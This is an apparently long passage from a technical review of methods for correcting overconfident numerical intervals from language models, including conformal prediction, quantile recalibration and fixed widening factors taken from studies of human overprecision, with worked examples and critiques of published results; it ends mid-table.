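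The closest evidence concerns yes-or-no forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions about news events. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. On 965 new questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 11.0 points to 4.3 after training with a logarithmic score, but only to 9.5 with a score that mainly rewards accuracy near 50%. Both scores are proper, meaning that honest reporting is the best strategy under either, but with limited training they produced quite different forecasters.

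The same method could work for intervals, but it may be harder to get right. On any single question, the narrowest interval that contains the answer scores best, so a model learns caution only from its misses on other questions. A miss caused by answering in the wrong units can add over 100 points to a log interval score, while reasonable changes in width change it by less than one, so a few unit errors could outweigh everything else the model might learn. Turtel and colleagues limited the effect of extreme forecasts by keeping all probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. An interval score would probably need a similar cap, and it would have to be high enough that a model still gains by widening an interval that is badly wrong.

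## How do conformal prediction and other fitted corrections widen intervals?

Fitted corrections measure how far a model's intervals missed on questions with known answers, then widen its new intervals to match. The best-known method, conformal prediction, raised coverage close to the nominal level in two studies of language models' estimates. It guarantees average coverage even if the model is inaccurate, but it needs a set of past answers, and the corrected intervals can be very wide when the original ones are poor.

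### Split conformal prediction step by step

In its most common form, split conformal prediction, the data that set the correction must be separate from the data that trained the model. The developer has already trained the language model, so the user only has to collect fresh questions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, of the kind you will ask later, and have the model give an interval for each. This is the calibration set.
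2. Score each interval by how badly it missed. If the interval has centre *c* and half-width *h* and the true value is *y*, a simple score is |*y* − *c*|/*h*. This is the widening factor that would just have reached the truth, so a score of 1 or less is a hit.
3. Rank the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take score number *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up and α is one minus the nominal level. Call this score *q*.
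5. Multiply the half-width of every new interval by *q*.

Suppose a model has answered nine questions, and the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.8 and 4.5. Only four intervals contained the truth. For 90% intervals, *k* is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the factor is the ninth score, 4.5. For 80% intervals, *k* is 8 and the factor is 2.8. If the model answers a new question with 200 ± 20, the corrected interval is 200 ± 90 at the 90% level and 200 ± 56 at the 80% level.

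Both factors come from the same nine intervals, so you can ask a model for one kind of interval and get every other level from the ranking. This is useful because models barely adjust their widths when a prompt requests a different level. The correction can also narrow intervals, because *q* is below 1 when a model's ranges are too wide.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new questions together would not change their joint distribution. Questions drawn at random from one large pool meet this condition.

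Put the new question's score together with the *n* old ones, and suppose that no two are equal. If the questions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The corrected interval contains the truth exactly when the new score is at most *q*, the *k*-th smallest old score, and this happens when the new score is among the lowest *k* of all *n* + 1. Therefore

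$$P(\text{the interval contains the truth}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than one to *k*, so the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new score is ranked together with the *n* earlier ones. For example, a tenth score has a one-in-ten chance of being larger than all nine earlier ones, so even using the largest of the nine as the cutoff gives only 90% coverage.

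The proof doesn't require errors to follow a normal curve or the model to know anything about its own uncertainty. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the resulting intervals are then useless. Good coverage after the correction is therefore no evidence that a model can judge its own uncertainty. Qin and Andriushchenko give a similar reason for evaluating the intervals that models give without help in their benchmark.

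With language models, the assumption can easily fail unnoticed. If a model saw the calibration answers during training, its errors on those questions will be unusually small, and so will the factor. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes the same problem in ordinary statistical models, whose errors on their training data can be close to zero. Choosing a prompt because it did well on the calibration questions has a similar but milder effect. If the model refuses some questions, the guarantee covers only the sort it answers. Moving to new topics, later dates or newer models can also break the assumption.

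### An added margin, a multiplied width or logarithms

The proof works for any score, so researchers can choose how the correction widens an interval. Romano and colleagues add the same margin to every interval. For an interval from *l* to *u*, the score is the distance by which the truth lies outside,

$$s = \max(l-y,\; y-u),$$

and the new interval is [*l* − *q*, *u* + *q*]. The score is negative for a hit, so this version can narrow intervals too.

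An added margin works well when all the answers are in the same units. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) compared it with two rules that widen each interval in proportion to its width, using twelve datasets on subjects such as bicycle hire, house prices and medical spending. All three rules had average coverage close to 90% on most datasets, and the added margin gave the narrowest intervals on all twelve. One of the other rules, which gives exactly the same intervals as the multiplied half-width in the five steps above, typically produced intervals about 4% wider than the added margin did, and 15% wider in the worst case.

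That small advantage probably doesn't carry over to language models, because the questions they are asked often mix very different scales. Adding 1,000 to each side hardly changes a range for the population of Montreal, but it turns a range of 200 to 300 deaths into −800 to 1,300. Hobor and colleagues multiplied widths because the answers to their questions ran from proportions near zero to salaries in the thousands.

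The weakness of multiplication is that the score becomes enormous when the model's interval is very narrow. A model that answers "100 to 100" when the truth is 101 gets an infinite score, and if more than one answer in ten is like this, the 90% factor is infinite too. Sesia and Candès found that the second proportional rule, which divides by the distance from the median to the nearer bound, sometimes gave extremely wide intervals when that distance was close to zero. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the width before dividing, which Romano and colleagues found helped considerably with a similar method.

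A third option is to widen on logarithms. The centre is then *g* = √(*lu*), the half-width becomes a ratio ρ = √(*u*/*l*), and a factor of *q* gives

$$\left[\frac{g}{\rho^{\,q}},\; g\rho^{\,q}\right].$$

Doubling the width of the interval [50, 200] on the plain scale, where its centre is 125 and its half-width is 75, gives [−25, 275]. On a logarithmic scale, the centre is 100 and the interval runs from half to twice that, so doubling its width gives a quarter to four times the centre, or [25, 400]. If the quantity is a population or a price, a lower bound of −25 is useless, but a lower bound of 25 still rules out some possible values.

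Logarithms also handle large misses better. If the true value is 800, the range [50, 200] has to be widened by a factor of 9 on the plain scale, which gives [−550, 800]. On the log scale a factor of 3 is enough, which gives [12.5, 800]. The plain scale also understates misses in the other direction. Widening [50, 200] by a factor of only 1.67 extends it to zero, so a positive true value below the range always scores less than 1.67, even when the estimate was far too high.

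Adding a margin to an interval on a logarithmic scale multiplies the upper bound and divides the lower bound by the same number. Epstein and colleagues used this rule for FermiEval, where the models give their bounds as powers of ten. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which predicts a language model's performance from the computing power and data used to train it, also builds its intervals from errors on logarithms. Its 90% intervals extend by different amounts above and below the prediction.

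| Rule | Score | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Added margin | Distance outside the interval | Answers in the same units |
| Multiplied width | Error divided by half-width | Mixed scales, if wider intervals go with larger errors |
| Added margin on logarithms | Ratio by which the interval missed | Mixed scales, positive numbers, unreliable widths |
| Multiplied width on logarithms | Log error divided by log half-width | Mixed scales, positive numbers, reliable widths |

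Logarithms don't work for zero or negative numbers, and widening on a log scale can push a percentage above 100. For example, doubling the width of the range 50–95% on that scale gives 36–131%. Using the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), keeps the range below 100% and gives about 19–99%. The guarantee holds on any such scale, as long as scoring and widening use the same one. Cutting off impossible values afterwards, such as the negative part of [−25, 275], does no harm because the true value can't be there.

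The choice between adding a margin and multiplying the width depends mainly on whether a model gives wider intervals where its errors are larger. If it does, multiplying preserves that pattern. If its widths are mostly noise, multiplying them by 5 also multiplies the noise by 5, and adding a constant margin on the log scale is likely to be better. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Hobor and colleagues compared two rules on the same answers.

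A small test on time series gives some support to multiplying the stated widths. *TEMPER* (2026) presents a forecasting program that isn't a language model and compares the program's raw intervals with two conformal versions. One version multiplies the stated widths, and the other ignores them and sets a new width from past errors alone.

| Intervals | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
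| Raw | 54.2% | 6.25% | 29.47% |
| New width from past errors | 83.3% | 21.85% | 22.24% |
| Stated width multiplied | 95.8% | 17.68% | 18.41% |

Multiplying gave higher coverage with narrower intervals, so the program's stated widths must have contained useful information. But there were only 24 test forecasts, and the gap in coverage between the two corrections is a difference of three forecasts.

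### Moving an interval as well as widening it

All of these rules treat the two ends alike, which makes intervals wider than necessary if a model usually errs in one direction. Romano and colleagues describe a version that fits a separate margin for each end. For a 90% interval, each margin allows a 5% chance of a miss on its side. Either margin can be negative, so the correction can shift an interval as well as widen it. If the margins fitted to past answers are −5 at the lower end and +25 at the upper end, then [10, 26] becomes [15, 51]. The symmetric rule would need a margin of 25 on both sides to reach 51, which would give [−15, 51].

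Separate margins made intervals longer in Romano and colleagues' tests. With neural networks, the average length rose from 1.40 to 1.58, while coverage stayed about the same. Those networks had learned their bounds from thousands of examples in the same dataset, so they probably had little consistent bias to remove. Language models can have a large consistent bias, as they did on Hobor and colleagues' American health questions. Separate margins might therefore produce shorter intervals for language models, though neither study tested this. They also need about twice as many past answers, because each end has to meet a stricter coverage level.

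### How many past answers it takes

The rule needs score number *k* to exist, so *k* can't be larger than *n*. This means that (*n* + 1)(1 − α) ≤ *n*, which rearranges to

$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

A finite 90% conformal interval requires at least 0.9/0.1 = 9 calibration answers. With eight, the width would depend on the ninth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide interval keeps the coverage guarantee.

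| Nominal level | Smallest usable set | Coverage in an unlucky case (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | below 47% |
| 90% | 9 | below 72% |
| 95% | 19 | below 85% |
| 99% | 99 | below 97% |

The last column is there because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a researcher might have drawn. Any one set gives one factor, and the coverage of that factor on future questions may be higher or lower than the nominal level. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives the exact distribution for independent questions without ties:

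$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

A beta distribution describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1, in this case the true coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) approximates its variance as α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2). At the 90% level with *n* = 30, the standard deviation is √(0.09/32), or 5.3 percentage points. Nine times in ten, the true coverage will be between about 80% and 97%, and it has a 41% chance of being below 90%. With *n* = 500, the standard deviation is 1.3 points and the corresponding range is 88% to 92%.

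This variation is separate from the sampling error in a test. A researcher who fits a factor on 30 answers and checks it on 70 others has to allow for chance in both samples, because luck in either may produce a good result.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that the average guarantee means little with small datasets, and propose a guarantee for the single correction that a user has. Coverage follows a beta distribution, so if you use the largest of *n* scores, the chance that coverage is below 90% is 0.9 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 29. So 29 answers are enough to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, compared with nine for the average guarantee. The intervals will usually be wider than necessary, because the largest of 29 scores gives 96.7% coverage on average.

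For most uses, a few hundred answers seem a sensible target. Nine are enough for the theorem but leave far too much to luck.

### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues fitted their margins on FermiEval's training questions. They report that conformal prediction brought every model's coverage close to the nominal level at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. Before the correction, average coverage at the 99% level was about 65%.

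The interval scores also improved, so the extra coverage outweighed the extra width. The table gives the average for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok.

| Nominal level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The paper's abstract reports a 54% improvement, which matches the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% level. The gain is largest at 99% because the models hardly widened their intervals for that level, and the penalty for a miss is ten times as large as at 90%.

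Epstein and colleagues don't report the size of the margins, but their scores imply a minimum. GPT-4o-mini's average score at the 99% level fell by 129. Widening every interval by one power of ten at each end adds 2 to each score for width and removes at most 200 from the scores of the 36% of intervals that missed, so it lowers the average by at most 70. The margin must therefore be at least about two powers of ten, which would turn a range of 1,000 to 100,000 into roughly 10 to 10 million or wider. A range that wide may reflect the real uncertainty in a rough estimate of how many pennies cover a state, but few people could base a decision on it.

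The 99% margin also depends on very few questions. If all 500 training questions were in the calibration set, *k* is 496, so the margin is the fifth-largest score. At 99.8%, *k* is 500, so the worst miss alone sets the margin for every future question. Some of FermiEval's answers appear to be wrong, and because conformal prediction fits the margins to the answer key, a few badly wrong answers could be enough to inflate them.

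Whole powers of ten also produce many tied scores. The lower limit on coverage still holds with ties, but the upper limit doesn't, so the intervals can be wider than necessary. Romano and colleagues saw this with one of their methods on two Facebook comment datasets.

### Hobor and colleagues' population statistics

Hobor and colleagues corrected the 95% intervals separately for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset. They used 30% of the answers in each group to fit the correction and the other 70% to test it. Coverage, which had been between 9% and 44%, came close to 95% for most groups.

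This is a large improvement, but two of the paper's statements about it need correcting. The first is that "model intervals must be expanded 2–5×" to achieve proper coverage. The score in the study is the error divided by the full width of the interval, and the corrected interval extends by *q* full widths on each side of the estimate:

$$[\hat y - q(u-l),\; \hat y + q(u-l)].$$

The new width is 2*q*(*u* − *l*), so a *q* of 2 to 5 makes the interval 4 to 10 times as wide. For example, if a model answers 100 with a range of [80, 120] and *q* is 2, the new range is [20, 180], which is 160 wide instead of 40.

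Suppose a model estimates that 18% of people have a condition, with a range of 15% to 21%. Widening the range by a factor of 4 gives 6% to 30%, which may still be informative, but a factor of 10 gives −12% to 48%, which covers nearly half the scale. Hobor and colleagues report no interval scores, so it's unclear how much useful information the corrected intervals kept. Widening the intervals on the log-odds scale would at least have kept the percentages between 0 and 100.

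A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration answers per group, not 15 as the second statement claims. With 15, the formula requires the sixteenth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, and using the largest score guarantees only 15/16 coverage, or 93.75%. That shortfall is small, but chance can lower coverage much further. With 15 answers, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true coverage will be below 82%.

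Each dataset had 100 questions, so even the full groups had no more than 30 calibration answers. At the 95% level, the formula picks the largest score for any set of 19 to 38 answers, so the model's single worst miss set the widening factor in all of these groups. One odd question or one answer in the wrong units could therefore make every interval in a group several times too wide. With 30 answers, average coverage would be 30/31, or 96.8%, and about nine groups in ten should have true coverage between 90% and 99.8%. Most groups had results near 95%, which fits these figures well.

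Pooling the four datasets for each model would give up to 120 calibration answers, and the factor would be the sixth-largest score. This factor would be much more stable, but it would guarantee coverage only on average across the four subjects.

### Ratings by several models

Conformal prediction can also correct intervals merged from several replies or several models, giving them a nominal level that they otherwise lack. You can merge the intervals by any method, score the merged intervals on past questions and use those scores to set the margin you add.

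In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) did something similar with ratings that three language models gave to summaries and pieces of reasoning. The aim was an interval that contained the human rating 90% of the time. Liu built a conformal interval for each model, averaged the bounds with more weight on the more reliable models, and used a separate 10% of the data to correct the average. The method of Romano and colleagues reached or nearly reached 90% coverage in almost every case but gave the widest intervals. Some newer methods gave narrower intervals, but their coverage was often below 85%.

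Those shortfalls are surprising because Liu repeated each test with 30 random splits of the data. Random splitting makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable, so a correctly applied method should average at least 90% coverage. Results below 85% suggest that the procedure violated the method's assumptions, perhaps by using the same answers to fit a model and to rank its errors. Any conformal method's coverage is therefore worth checking on a third set of questions, even though the theorem seems to make this unnecessary.

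### When the intervals are already good

Conformal prediction adds little when the original intervals already have about the right coverage. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) tested it on a neural network's forecasts of British electricity prices. The raw 90% intervals contained 89.5% of prices. The correction raised this to 91.2% and widened the intervals by about 6%, but the interval score hardly changed, going from 51.2 to 51.3. The correction moved the bounds but added no information about when prices would jump.

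The quality of the starting intervals matters more than the correction. Romano and colleagues compared methods on eleven datasets, and all the conformal ones had coverage of about 90%. With neural networks, the average interval length was 2.16 when all intervals had the same width, 1.81 when the width followed an estimate of the likely error, and 1.40 when the network had learned the bounds directly. For language models, this is a good reason to improve the prompt before fitting the correction.

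### Quantile recalibration

Conformal prediction, as described so far, corrects one level at a time. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct a whole probability distribution at once. Their method relabels a forecast's quantiles. If only 80 of 100 past outcomes fell below a model's 95% quantile, that quantile becomes the 80% quantile.

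To apply this correction, you take each past forecast *F* and calculate *F*(*y*), the probability the model gave to values up to the true one, *y*. Then, for every probability *p*, you find the share of past questions on which *F*(*y*) was at most *p*. Kuleshov and colleagues fit a curve *R* through these shares with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. For a new forecast *F*, the corrected probability of values up to *x* is *R*(*F*(*x*)). The ends of the 90% interval are the values of *x* where this probability equals 5% and 95%.

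*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) gives a short proof that this works if the exact curve is known. Let *T*(*u*) be the true probability that *F*(*Y*) is at most *u*, where *Y* is the outcome. If *T* is strictly increasing, then

$$P(T(F(Y)) \le u) = P(F(Y) \le T^{-1}(u)) = u,$$

so outcomes fall below each corrected quantile exactly as often as they should.

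Unlike a widening factor, the method corrects each confidence level separately, so it can handle models whose coverage falls further short at higher levels. It also adjusts the two sides of the interval separately. If 70% of past outcomes were above the model's median, for example, it shifts the median up.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with two kinds of statistical model, a neural network and a simpler one. They measured calibration error, which compares the stated probability of each quantile with the observed frequency. For the neural network, the error fell on all eight datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For the simpler model, it fell on six and rose slightly on the other two.

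The method lacks the guarantee for small samples. It produces correct intervals given enough independent data, but with 30 answers, the ends of the curve, which determine a 95% interval, depend on one or two answers. It also needs a full distribution from the model, not just two bounds.

The tails are a problem especially for overconfident models, because relabelling can only select from quantiles the model has already supplied. If the model's 95% quantile is really the 80% quantile and the errors follow a normal curve, the corrected 95% quantile is roughly the model's 99.9% quantile. A model that has stated only its 5th and 95th percentiles has supplied no quantile that far out, so someone has to assume a shape for the tail. If more than 5% of outcomes lie above every value the model considered possible, relabelling cannot produce the right upper bound, but a widening factor still could.

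Kuleshov and colleagues also describe a version that replaces *F*(*y*) with the error divided by the model's standard deviation. This avoids the tail problem and is much like the multiplied-width version of conformal prediction, but it keeps the sign of the error and doesn't adjust for small samples. OpenEstimate and the Metaculus tournaments both collect full distributions from language models, so their data would be good for comparing the two methods.

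### A single factor chosen for the best score

A simpler approach is to try many widening factors on past answers and keep the one with the lowest average interval score. Let *f* be the factor. The score for one question is then

$$S = 2fh + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(|y-c| - fh,\; 0).$$

Raising *f* slightly adds 2*h* to the score of every question, and subtracts 2*h*/α from the score of each question that the interval still misses. The average is lowest where the two balance:

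$$\frac{\text{total half-width of the intervals that still miss}}{\text{total half-width of all the intervals}} = \alpha.$$

With a limited number of answers, the two sides may not balance exactly at any factor. The best factor is then the smallest one at which the share on the left is no larger than α. If all the intervals are equally wide, this is nearly the conformal rule. In the example with nine scores, both rules give factors of 4.5 at 90% and 2.8 at 80%.

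If the widths differ, the best factor can give the wrong coverage. Suppose the question with the score of 4.5 had an interval one-tenth as wide as each of the other eight. Missing its answer would then add little to the penalty, so the best factor at the 90% level would fall from 4.5 to 2.8, which covers only eight of the nine answers. On the plain scale, the questions with the largest numbers would therefore almost entirely determine the factor, which is another reason to calculate the score on logarithms.

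The method gives up the coverage guarantee for a better average score. With equal widths, coverage on new questions falls short of the nominal level by less than 1/(*n* + 1) on average, a limit of about three percentage points for 30 answers and 0.2 for 500. The method also gives a finite factor for any number of answers, whereas conformal prediction requires an infinite interval if the set is too small. But the finite factor may be misleading, because with ten answers at the 95% level and equal widths, the best factor is the largest score, which gives average coverage of only 91%.

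Epstein and colleagues fitted a correction of this type to the probabilities behind GPT-4o-mini's replies. They raised each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaled the results to add up to one. A *T* above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. They then chose the single *T* with the lowest average score across all levels. At every level, the correction scored worse than conformal prediction with the same model, by 13 points at 90%, 10 at 95% and 82 at 99%.

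Part of the difference probably comes from using one *T* for every level, since conformal prediction fits a new margin for each. The two methods also started from different intervals, and no value of *T* could extend a range beyond the 20 first tokens with recorded probabilities. A fairer comparison would fit one factor per level to the model's stated intervals. Epstein and colleagues also suggest penalizing the score when coverage falls below the target, which would reduce the incentive to sacrifice narrow intervals, but they did not test this.

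## Would a fixed factor from research on human overconfidence do as well?

A fixed factor from research on people would probably not do as well. People's 90% ranges contain the truth about half the time, which suggests widening them by a factor of about 2.4. That is nearly twice what the best forecaster among language models seems to need, and much less than most models need for population statistics. No one seems to have published a test of such a factor on models' intervals, so this comparison relies on calculations from published coverage figures. Unlike conformal prediction, a fixed factor needs no past answers, so it could be a reasonable starting point for someone who has only a few.

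### How narrow people's ranges are

Overprecision is psychologists' term for being too certain that one's estimate is accurate. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982) describes one of the earliest studies, in which untrained people estimated quartiles for unknown quantities. Half of the true values should fall between the lower and upper quartiles, but only about a third did.

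People do worse at higher confidence levels. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) note in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* that many people's 90% ranges contain the truth 40% to 60% of the time. Expertise does not reliably help. When IT professionals and university students gave ranges for figures about the IT industry and the university, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

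The largest body of evidence comes from company finance chiefs. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market's return over the following year, in 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011. Respondents gave one value that the return had "a 1-in-10 chance" of falling below and another that it had the same chance of exceeding. The resulting 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36.3% of the time, and 59% of the time even in the least volatile quarters.

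That sample is smaller than it looks, because all the executives in a given quarter forecast the same return and the one-year periods overlap. The thousands of forecasts therefore depend on about ten separate years of market history. Those years include the 2008 crash, so a calmer decade would probably have given a higher figure, though judging by the 59%, it would still have been well below 80%.

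People's overconfidence also depends on how the question is worded. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave the lower and upper bounds separately, with 90% certainty for each. In some of their tests, ranges were about 40% as wide as they should have been, so they would have to be widened by a factor of 2.5.

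### People also ignore the requested level

Language models barely widen their intervals when a prompt asks for more certainty, and people behave in much the same way. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments in which people gave ranges of about the same width across a wide range of requested confidence levels. They were therefore very overconfident at 90% but less so at 50%.

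People don't seem to believe the confidence levels on their own intervals, either. When Teigen and Jørgensen asked people how confident they were in their 90% intervals, the answer could be 50% or less. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author describe an experiment in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were right; the average estimate was six. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, also found that changing the requested confidence level had no effect on how confident people felt, and that this confidence varied a lot between individuals.

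So a good part of what looks like overconfidence may be a failure to turn "90%" into a width. This makes it more plausible that people and language models share a problem, but it counts against using a single factor, because if a range stays the same whatever level the question names, the correction has to grow with the level. A range that contains the truth half the time needs no widening to serve as a 50% interval, but has to be 2.4 times as wide for 90% and 3.8 times as wide for 99%.

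### From a hit rate to a factor

These factors come from a simple formula. Suppose that the errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ around the centre of the interval. Write *z*(*q*) for the number of standard deviations below which a share *q* of a normal curve lies, so that *z*(0.95) is 1.645. An interval with coverage *C* then has a half-width of *z*((1 + *C*)/2) × σ. To reach a nominal level *p*, it needs a half-width of *z*((1 + *p*)/2) × σ. Dividing one by the other gives the widening factor,

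$$k = \frac{z\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)}{z\left(\frac{1+C}{2}\right)}.$$

For 90% ranges with 50% coverage, this is 1.645/0.674, or 2.4.

| People's ranges | Nominal level | Coverage | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | 50% | 33% | 1.6 |
| Typical 90% ranges | 90% | 50% | 2.4 |
| Ben-David and colleagues, all quarters | 80% | 36% | 2.7 |
| Ben-David and colleagues, calmest quarters | 80% | 59% | 1.6 |

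The finance chiefs' ranges provide a check on the formula. They were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, whereas the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual one-year returns were 42.2 points apart. The ratio is 2.9, close to the formula's 2.7. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) also found that the finance chiefs' forecasts were not systematically too high or too low, so widening their ranges around the centre is the right kind of correction.

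Even within this one group, the factor varies from 1.6 in calm quarters to well above 2.7 in turbulent ones. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were uncertain, but not by enough.

### Who recommends a fixed multiple

The clearest recommendation is in a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). He suggests writing down a guess and reasonable bounds without thinking hard about probability, then assuming you are as overconfident as Alpert and Raiffa's subjects. Going from 33% to 50% coverage takes a factor of 1.56, so he multiplies the range by 1.5. For a 95% interval, he multiplies by another 3. If the quantity must be positive, he does all this on a logarithmic scale.

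Gelman tried the correction on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady. His first range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, which it widened to 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure is 89,214, so the first range was already wide enough.

One example can't show whether the method works, but this one does show that a factor measured on one way of asking can be badly wrong for another. Gelman chose 100,000 yards as the upper bound because it was just above what a quarterback would gain by averaging 300 yards a game for 20 full seasons, and 20,000 as the lower bound because he found it hard to imagine a lower figure. Bounds like these are close to the limits of what is possible, so there was no reason to expect them to have only 33% coverage. Following the rule for 95% would have given a range of about 1,200 to 1.7 million yards.

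Alpert and Raiffa warned that telling people to give wider ranges is not enough, because the degree of overconfidence varies greatly between people and between questions. Gelman sent his idea to the psychologist Jon Baron, who doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently and thought that changing how people approach the question might help more.

A reader of the post reported that a fixed multiple has worked well for Ratings Central, a service that rates tournament players. The service asks tournament directors to estimate the strength of newcomers. It used to tell them to imagine the best and worst player they expected and divide the gap by six to get a standard deviation. That didn't work, so the service changed the divisor to four, which widens every estimate by a factor of 1.5. But it chose four after seeing how six performed on its own players, so the factor is closer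 to a fitted correction than to a borrowed one.

### Rescaling experts' ranges

A gentler correction uses the expert's own stated confidence. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of asking for an interval. In the three-point version, the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess for an interval with an assigned confidence level, such as 80%. In the four-step version, the expert gives the same three numbers without an assigned level, then states how likely the interval is to contain the truth.

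The analyst then converts each interval to a common confidence level, usually by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by the wanted level divided by the stated one. If an expert's best guess is 100, with a range of 80 to 130 and 60% confidence, the multiplier for an 80% interval is 80/60, or 1.33, and the new range is 73 to 140. If the errors are normal, the multiplier should be 1.52, so the rule widens the interval too little. The gap grows at higher levels. Going from 50% to 90% requires a factor of 2.4 under a normal curve, but the rule gives only 1.8.

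Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested health experts on rates of infectious diseases in two studies, with 21 and 24 participants, and 34 ecologists and biologists on populations of marine invertebrates in a third. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). This implies that the intervals still needed widening by a factor of only 1.3. The four-step version probably did better than the three-point one, but the estimated advantage ranges from almost nothing to very large.

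The four-step procedure might suit language models, because it does not require them to turn a probability into a width. The reasoning models in the LifeEval study were quite good at the reverse task, giving a probability for a fixed range. But the rescaling only works if the stated confidence is sound, and the chat models in that study would not have met this condition. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with question difficulty, so its intervals would all have received nearly the same multiplier.

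### Shlyakhter's heavier tails

A single factor on a normal curve also works poorly for very large errors. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, studied this by pairing old scientific measurements with later, much more precise ones and dividing each gap by the standard error that the original scientists had reported. For example, the accepted mass of the electron in 1961 was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value.

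If errors followed a normal curve, about 5% of measurements would be off by more than two standard errors. In Shlyakhter's three collections, from particle and nuclear physics, 15% to 30% were. About 5% were off by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times the share that a normal curve predicts. Bukhvostov (1997), in *On the probability distribution of the experimental results*, found a similar pattern in tables of particle properties, where errors became rarer with size much more slowly than a normal curve predicts.

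Shlyakhter explains this by supposing that scientists underestimate their uncertainty by different amounts. Let *t* be the true standard deviation divided by the reported one. If *t* were always 2, the errors would still follow a normal curve, only a wider one. But if *t* is 1 for some measurements and 5 for others, the few with a large *t* produce most of the extreme misses. He lets *t* follow the upper half of a normal curve that starts at 1 and has a spread of *u*. For large errors, the chance of being more than *x* reported standard deviations out is then approximately

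$$P(|\text{error}| > x) \approx e^{-x/(0.7u+0.6)}.$$

A *u* of about 1 fits the physical measurements, so a 95% interval has to extend 3.8 reported standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, a factor of 1.9. A *u* of about 3 fits United Nations population projections and American energy projections, so the interval has to extend 8.1 standard deviations, a factor of 4.1. With *u* at 3, the factor also rises with the nominal level, from about 3 at 68% to about 5 at 99%. Shlyakhter tested a normal curve with a single inflated standard deviation on the physics data and ruled it out because it fitted so poorly.

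These factors leave out the worst cases. In a companion chapter, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), Shlyakhter reports that about a quarter of the energy projections missed by more than 100 times the standard deviation he had inferred from their ranges. He excluded them because ordinary uncertainty in the forecasting model could not plausibly explain them. If he had included them, no factor below 100 would have raised coverage much above 75%. Language models' unit errors cause the same problem, and it seems better to catch them separately than to widen every interval to allow for them.

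The chapter also shows that better knowledge doesn't necessarily improve coverage. Physicists' measurements of the neutron's lifetime became much more accurate, but their reported errors shrank just as fast, so the misses stayed as large relative to the reported errors. The same could happen with successive language models if their intervals narrow as their estimates improve.

Shlyakhter recommends "default safety factors", but he derives them from past errors in the relevant field, and his figures for physics and for population projections differ by a factor of two. His work therefore gives little support for taking a widening factor from research on people's general knowledge and applying it to a language model's forecasts.

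### What the human factor would do to models

The table applies the formula to published coverage figures for language models. The last column shows the coverage that would result from multiplying every interval's width by 2.4, still assuming normal errors around the centre.

| Model and questions | Nominal level | Coverage | Implied factor | Coverage after widening by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
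| Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecasts | 90% | 79% | 1.3 | over 99% |
| GPT-5.4, forecasts | 90% | 75% | 1.4 | 99% |
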